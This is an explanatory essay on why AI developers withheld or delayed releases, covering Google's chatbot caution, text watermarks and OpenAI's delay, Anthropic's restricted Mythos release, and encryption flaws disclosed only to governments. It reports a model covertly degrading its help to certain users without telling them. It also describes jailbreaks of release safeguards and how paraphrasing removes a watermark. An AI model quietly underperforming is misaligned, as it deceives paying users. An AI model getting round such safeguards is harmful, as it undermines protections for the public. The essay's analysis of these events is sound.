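A chatbot could have threatened Google's advertising in two ways. It might have said something offensive and driven away people and advertisers, or it might have replaced Google's own search engine by answering questions so fully that nobody clicked on the advertisements. The evidence from before ChatGPT's release is mostly about the first danger. Current and former employees told the Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary of what public demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising. Google's fear that chatbots would replace search is clearer after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it was worried about ChatGPT's effect on search.

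Google's openness about its research also makes deliberate suppression less likely. It published the Transformer in 2017, then papers on Meena and *LaMDA* (2022). A company trying to keep chatbots off the market to protect its search engine would have been foolish to explain to competitors how to build them. Google's managers more likely underestimated how soon somebody else would release one. If they had expected it, they would have had a good reason to launch first.

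Bard's timing shows that Google's standard for release depended on competition. Google said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement about chatbots. LaMDA had improved since 2020 but still invented answers. Releasing Bard then was consistent with both caution and commercial self-interest, since the public already had ChatGPT.

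### Search advertising after the chatbots arrived

In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links in many American search results. By July 2025 the summaries reached more than two billion people a month. Google told investors that it earned about as much from advertising on searches with the summaries as on searches without them. Alphabet's revenue from search and related advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025.

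The evidence for 2026 is less direct. That March, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported that Google's strong cash flow let it borrow less for AI than other large cloud companies. By July, the cash flow had turned negative, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Heavy spending on data centres also reduces cash flow, so the drop is not by itself a sign of trouble in search.

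So far, AI answers have not ruined Google's main business. Other websites seem to have suffered much of the damage. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. Google's executives had also worried about harming other websites, since search depends on websites that let Google use their pages.

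Despite these results, the fear may still have been reasonable in 2021. Google designed AI Overviews to fit around links and advertisements, and introduced them when users could already turn to other companies' chatbots. A free-standing Google chatbot in 2021 might have drawn people away from search sooner. But if managers held LaMDA back to protect search revenue, they probably overestimated the danger.

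### DeepMind's unpublished papers

Google became more secretive about its research after ChatGPT came out. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* reports that some papers had to wait six months and that authors needed several approvals.

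DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, the team where Shazeer had worked. Researchers working on Google's commercial Gemini models now had more access to resources than other researchers. A former scientist complained that the company now cared more about the product and less about "research for the public good".

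Keeping a useful method from competitors for six months is an ordinary business decision, and DeepMind could use the method in the meantime. Some other reported cases are harder to justify. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* describes researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models, which customers and safety researchers would want to know about. DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Rivalry alone doesn't explain that decision very well, since publishing the work would have embarrassed a competitor.

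Other companies have become more secretive too. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared. Google had learned from ChatGPT what a rival could do with published work. Publishing less may make the next rival's product more expensive to develop.

### How a text watermark works

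A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Usually several tokens would fit, and the model picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. A watermark uses these choices to leave a pattern that readers cannot see but that anyone with a secret key can detect.

Adobe describes one method, which comes from a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model generates each token, the program uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. The detector repeats the sorting for each token in a passage and counts how many were green.

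Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each token and the nudge raises the share of green tokens to 65%. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, and would reach 117 by luck only about 1% of the time. A marked passage would contain about 130. A detector that flagged every passage with at least 117 would catch about 98% of the marked ones. With only 50 tokens, chance matters more, and a detector that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of human passages would catch about 40% of marked ones.

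Changing a quarter of a passage's tokens can remove most of the watermark's signal. Suppose the green list for each token depends on the four tokens before it. A token then carries the signal only if it and the previous four are all unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance of that is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%. The expected number of green tokens in the 200-token passage falls from 130 to about 107, so the detector will usually miss the watermark.

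In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermarking method that does not favour any group of words. The program uses a key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1. It then raises *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that word, and picks the word with the highest result. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, and "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.7, the results are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the program picks "grey". Over many different contexts with the same probabilities, it would still pick "overcast" 60% of the time. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, which a detector with the key can measure.

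Both methods need places in the text where the model can choose between several words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Only one word is right after "Principia", so that word can't carry the watermark. Computer code and short factual answers leave fewer choices than essays do, so they carry less of the signal.

### Why OpenAI held the watermark back

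In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had spent about two years debating whether to release a watermark, which had been ready for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a person familiar with the project, who told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." Internal documents described the tool as "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal.

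The documents also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. In the other, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users, and BGR reports that 69% expected false accusations of cheating and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Most of the people who wanted the tool were not customers OpenAI risked losing.

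OpenAI confirmed that the tool existed but gave other reasons for waiting. According to TechSpot, it said the watermark survived light paraphrasing but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. This objection is fair, but many students who copy from ChatGPT would not bother to do either, so the tool would still have been useful to teachers.

OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by people who write in English as a second language. Tom's Hardware instead describes the concern as a possible bias against them. A watermark detector does not mistake unusual English for machine writing, because it checks only for the key's pattern. OpenAI's earlier detector, which it withdrew after seven months, was designed to recognise AI text without a watermark and was often wrong.

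Even a good watermark can lead to false accusations. Suppose 900 students write their own essays and 100 hand in watermarked text. A detector that catches 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would identify 80 of the cheats and accuse nine honest students, so about one accusation in ten would be false. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text, but the detector would then have missed more cheats.

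### European law and the fear of losing customers

OpenAI's users had objected to a watermark that rivals did not have, and a law that binds every company removes much of that problem. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls for an invisible watermark but exempts text under 200 tokens, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

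Google had already shown that a watermark was commercially practical. Its method, SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses the same general approach as Aaronson's. Google DeepMind had watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers. In mid-2026 the blogger mvidmar described Google as the only company with a text watermark in regular use. Few users seem to have noticed. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) pointed out that many people were upset when Anthropic announced a version of the same method for its Claude models that August, even though Gemini's text apparently already had a watermark.

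That reaction is the closest we have to a test of OpenAI's survey. Dozens of people posted that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, and one told Business Insider he was moving to Cursor and Grok. But Anthropic said it had seen no rise in cancellations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* also found no evidence of a material loss of customers. It was still early, and Anthropic had an interest in reporting no rise. The survey's 30% still looks like a large overestimate of how many people would leave, although many of ChatGPT's users in 2023 may have been students with more to fear from detection.

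OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 and presented it as a response to the AI Act in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. In tests on psychology texts, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that detection was substantially worse for mathematics. These rates are well below the older figure of 99.9%, but that figure came without a passage length or false-alarm rate, and textGrain may not be the same tool.

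OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for text they generate through OpenAI's API. Only approved researchers and organisations can use the detector. Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

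### How well the evidence supports each motive

OpenAI's commercial motive is better documented than Google's. While OpenAI was deciding what to do, it measured the possible loss of customers in a survey, and journalists saw the internal documents. The documents do not prove that the survey was decisive, and OpenAI's worries about evasion and false accusations were real. But those worries are mainly reasons to restrict the detector. They do not explain why OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's text unmarked outside Europe, since it could mark text everywhere and still decide who may check it. OpenAI says the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Anthropic marks text worldwide, but only because it has not yet found a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

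The evidence about Google comes mainly from interviews with current and former employees, most of them unnamed. It better supports the view that Google withheld its chatbot for fear of embarrassing errors, as the company said at the time, than the view that it was protecting search from a superior product. The two motives overlap, since Google's reputation was so valuable partly because its advertising depended on it.

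Google withheld a product that people wanted to use, so a competitor could end the delay by offering a similar one. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, had little reason to want a watermark, and the teachers and readers who did want one could not get it by switching to another chatbot. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to keep waiting, and it took a law to change that incentive.

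## Claude Mythos Preview: nine weeks of restricted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important programs before attackers had anything similar. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model at least as capable that passes risky requests to a weaker one. Fear of misuse explains most of what Anthropic did, but a shortage of computing power and a wish to stop rivals copying the model would have favoured a similar delay. When the delay ended, defenders had repaired only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software.

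### Who had the model and who did not

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The maintainers of both programs fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them.

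Attackers and defenders both want this ability, but defenders need more time to benefit from it. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Giving everyone the model on the same day would therefore give attackers a temporary advantage, so Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

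| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more, once they meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both | No customers |
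| 26 June | The government approves a partial return | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public |

Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, had access to the model, so Anthropic did not keep it from all its competitors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum also gained access to Mythos without authorization on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

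### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how it did so. Classifiers screen for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that seem to be part of distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

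The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of the model's abilities, but Anthropic continued to withhold the model's hacking ability. In October it was still vetting security professionals through a programme with three levels of access before giving them that ability.

The timing of the safeguards is odd. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) still listed such safeguards among the things the company had "yet to develop". A week later Anthropic said they were robust enough for a general release.

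Anthropic can hardly have done all the work in those seven days, and its later statements suggest that it started earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that internal and outside teams, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the preceding weeks. The safeguards probably existed on 2 June but had not yet passed their tests. Even so, that day's announcement would have led readers to expect a longer wait.

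Bug bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, but the British institute made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway and deliberately made its classifiers over-sensitive, so that most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. It said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, even if the classifiers were too broad.

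No rival had forced Anthropic's decision the way ChatGPT forced Google's. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. If it trusted that forecast, it could have spent the summer making the filters more precise without losing its lead. It evidently placed a high value on getting the model to customers quickly once it judged that the main danger was under control.

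### Commercial reasons for the delay

On the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argued that the real constraint was hardware and that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run. This has some support. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, so a task with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would cost $20. The same task would cost $50 with Mythos Preview. If prices roughly follow running costs, a public launch of Mythos Preview in April would have needed much more computing power per task than Fable 5 did. Even in June, Anthropic was short of capacity. It included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks at first and said it would restore the model to them when it had enough computers.

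Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains why this matters more for AI than for earlier internet businesses, which could serve one more user for almost nothing. A chip running Mythos cannot run Opus for another customer at the same time, so the cost of a launch includes the sales the company gives up elsewhere.

A shortage does not explain how Anthropic chose its users, though, because the company could have sold the model at a high price to anyone willing to pay. Instead, it offered free use to organisations whose software many people depend on. That use was worth $100 million at list prices but would have cost Anthropic less to provide. The shortage may have mattered mainly by reducing the revenue Anthropic lost through caution. If it could not have served many more customers in April, it gave up little by turning them away.

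Restricted access also protects a model from distillation. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that leading developers have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that competitors, mostly in China, then copy and offer cheaply. A model with 50 vetted users gives copiers much less to work with than one open to everybody. Anthropic openly treats distillation as a danger, but on security grounds, saying that copies could spread the model's abilities without its safeguards. This is true, but a company that wanted to protect its investment would also say it.

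Anthropic's first limits on Fable 5 are better evidence of rivalry. In the system card, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effect­ive help to people building frontier language models, without notifying them when it did so. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it did not want to speed up developers who lacked adequate safeguards, and noted that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

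AI researchers were furious. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work without telling the user. By 10 June Anthropic had backed down, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. It would now send such requests to a weaker model and tell the user. Secrecy might have made the limits harder to evade, but it also kept paying customers from knowing when the work was substandard. Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction, which serves both its competitive interest and its stated concern about safety.

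Critics also suspected that Anthropic was seeking sales and publicity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, resell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and large companies that came to rely on Mythos during the free period might later pay for it. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic did get a lot of attention by saying its model was too dangerous to release, as OpenAI had when it staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019. But it could have had most of that attention with a two-week delay, so publicity is a poor explanation for restricting access for nine weeks.

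Stratechery sympathises with people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but finds it plausible that Mythos was unusually capable and that the cautious release was justified. It argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons, and that these keep leading to policies that benefit its business. Its example is a new rule that let Anthropic keep business customers' Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. Anthropic said that it needed the conversations to detect attacks, that it would not train on them, and that the rule was damaging its goodwill with customers. Stratechery expects Anthropic to start training on them eventually because they are so valuable.

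If Stratechery is right, Anthropic had both safety and business reasons to delay, so this case offers little evidence of which motivated it. A delay that clearly cost Anthropic a lot of money would be more informative. This one probably wasn't that expensive, because Anthropic had limited computing power and no equal competitor during the nine weeks.

### Whether the withheld ability was scarce

Some security researchers doubted that Anthropic had withheld anything attackers could not already get. The security company AISLE gave eight small models isolated pieces of code containing flaws that Mythos had found, and reported that small models could recognise the flaws too. Another security company, Vidoc, reported a replication. Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models did.

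The main reply to AISLE was that pointing a model at the faulty code removes the hardest part of the job. Suppose a program consists of 10,000 functions, or self-contained pieces of code, and one of them has a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when it sees that function, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. On the whole program, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and somebody would have to check them to find the one real flaw. A stronger model with the same 90% success rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about ten. Both models would do equally well on a test that used only the faulty function.

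This reply is persuasive about AISLE's test, but it doesn't prove that only a frontier model can do the whole job. An attacker could run a cheap model over all the code and use other software to discard the false alarms. Mythos also made mistakes. Of the five vulnerabilities it reported in the widely used program curl, one was real, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms.

Evidence from complete tasks favours Anthropic more. Its update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British institute's simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The browser versions differed, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference is hard to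 explain by effort alone. The model also came first on two new academic benchmarks for exploiting flaws, whose development Anthropic had supported.

In the same update, Anthropic conceded that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. This claim is narrower than some of the April publicity suggested, and it is probably about right. Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to carry out a long attack with little human help, and to a much lesser extent the ability to find bugs.

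### The government takes the model off the market

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer that evening.

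The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that none of this was unique to Fable 5. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. This resembles the argument AISLE had made against Anthropic in April. The two positions are compatible, since a model can have rare abilities and still do ordinary things when someone tricks it. But Anthropic was now asking what an attacker would gain over existing tools, and it proposed making this the first criterion in an industry scale for rating jailbreaks.

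Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more innocent coding requests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to supply computing power for the government's own tests.

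Lawyers disagreed more about whether export law fitted the case than about the government's aims. Lawfare wrote that the department was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, a basis it found plausible on its face, but called the practical effect a "global kill switch". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asked whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a question and receives text in reply, while the model itself stays on the company's computers.

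Other critics objected to the way the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary licensing, imposed after the release instead of before it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that the repeated reversals undercut efforts to govern AI internationally. Some blamed Anthropic instead, and *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the view that the company's own warnings had invited the controls.

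During those 19 days, the government was withholding Fable 5 from the public and Anthropic was trying to get it back on sale. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, but that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Stratechery notes that cynics asked why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous would fight a government that was restricting it. The answer depends on whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic thought they reduced the risk to that of models already on the market, and it said that researchers at the government's testing centre agreed the safeguards were extremely strong.

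The episode gave the government a larger role in later releases. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, before the dispute. In early August his administration reportedly settled on a framework for the most capable models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes this framework as "voluntary" in name only. Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unpublished in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. When a developer delays a model now, outsiders will find it harder to tell how much of the decision was its own.

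### How many flaws defenders fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks into the project, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Most were in the partners' own software. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and published detailed figures for those scans.

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
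|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, fixed | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone else checked them. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix. The Hacker News (2026) reported 97 fixes, including those for less serious flaws.

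Finding flaws had become much faster than reporting and fixing them. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. Maintainers then took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Nine weeks was also short by the industry's usual standards. Researchers normally give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to install it. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April and took the average two weeks would have had a fix by 21 April. The 45 days for installation would then have ended on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 came out, so defenders could complete the process only for flaws reported in the first few days. Several partners had more time because they had been using the model for some weeks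 before April.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an early September review of Anthropic's public ledger of findings by the security company VulnCheck, suggests that progress stayed slow. The ledger listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings and marked 202 of those as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

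The ledger understates what the project did. It shows 202 fixes for 26,153 findings, a dismal rate of less than 1%, but most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked. The ledger also omits much of what partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla made 271 repairs to Firefox alone, more than the ledger's entire count. The May update did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total in their own software, so the share of the most important software that became safer is unknown.

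Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, even without Mythos. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product for finding and repairing flaws, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 of them, though many may have been minor. The comparison suggests that open-source projects were held back by a shortage of people to check and install repairs, which a few more weeks of exclusive access to a better model would not have fixed.

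The head start partly continued after 9 June, because Fable 5's classifiers still kept most of the hacking ability from the public. So the nine weeks probably did more good by giving Anthropic time to build those classifiers than by letting defenders fix flaws. If attackers had found a universal jailbreak that summer, they could have used the model to look for thousands of unrepaired flaws.

### Gemini 4 Argon

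Google also released its Gemini 4 Argon model in stages, but much faster, limiting it to cyber defenders on 30 September 2026 and opening it more widely on 13 October. Fable 5 had been on sale for most of the summer, so Google had less reason to think a long delay would keep a new ability from attackers, and a stronger commercial reason not to wait. Thirteen days is less than the average time open-source maintainers needed to fix one serious flaw Mythos had found. Defenders could begin searching their software before the wider release, but would have to make most of the repairs after it.

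## Code-breaking discoveries disclosed only to governments

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government and kept the details from the public. A maintainer can often fix a software flaw in a couple of weeks, but replacing a weak encryption method everywhere takes years, so secrecy gives users time to switch. It also leaves the United States with knowledge that could help it read other countries' messages. Fear of harm is a convincing reason for the secrecy, but the government strongly influenced the decision, so it is hard to know what the companies would have done on their own.

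### What a secret break is worth to a state

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. Someone who could break both could read private messages and pass off malicious software as genuine.

Much of this depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer picks a secret number, uses it to calculate a point on a curve, and makes the point public. An attacker has to work back from the point to the number. For the common 256-bit curves, the best published method takes about 2^128 steps, or roughly 11 trillion years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second.

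If somebody found a shortcut that took 2^80 steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. An ordinary criminal has no such machine, but a rich state could build one and use it on a few important keys. If the shortcut took 2^100 steps, the machine would need about 40,000 years, and the discovery would only be a warning of better attacks to come. Cryptographers might call the encryption method "broken" in either case.

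A state with a practical way to break an encryption method could also read messages it had recorded years earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, warned about this in 2023 and was most worried about information that has to stay secret for a long time. If a diplomat sends a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2046, changing the ministry's encryption in 2028 won't protect a copy that a rival has already stored.

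Breaking a rival's encryption is most useful while the rival does not know about it, because a rival that finds out will change its encryption. Britain read German Enigma messages during the Second World War and kept this secret until the 1970s.

### From 30 November to 5 December

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography, which protects keys with hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two US standards for post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand future quantum computers), ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices.

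*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the panel found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The new method is faster only for keys much larger than those in use. Anthropic still recommended both standards, though it said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice. Publishing therefore put few users at risk, and it let other cryptographers check the mathematics.

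On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. The agencies named neither the companies nor the encryption methods. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the advice within hours.

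Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it through classified channels. Whitehouse said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

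Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

### What outsiders know

| Question | Confirmed | Still secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Whether both found the same ones, and whether the NSA already knew |
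| Which methods are weak? | Some in current use, but not the US post-quantum standards | Their names |
| How serious is it? | No immediate and widespread threat | What an attack would cost |
| Who decided on silence? | The companies and the government discussed it | Who had the final say |

Cryptographers have tried to infer from the NSA's guidance which methods are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but accepted RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as a stopgap. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also expected the attack to work on ordinary computers, since the NSA had not mentioned a major advance in quantum computing.

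The guidance alone is weak evidence for this. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so its list can leave out a sound one. The agency had also dropped P-256, one of the most widely used 256-bit curves, about a decade earlier. But *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) gives two other hints. It quotes Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, and it reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain P-256 keys in March 2027. Valsorda is probably right, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it publicly.

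Because of this uncertainty, an engineer who has to choose an interim method this month cannot tell whose advice to follow. Valsorda suggests using RSA temporarily for systems that cannot yet use post-quantum methods. But according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that people without solid information are panicking and that this makes a major upgrade more expensive.

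The official reassurances are narrower than they first appear. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". Valsorda thought the American wording could describe an attack that only a few organisations could afford. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These accounts are compatible if the weaknesses greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs, but not yet by enough for anyone to have carried one out.

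### What secrecy gives the United States

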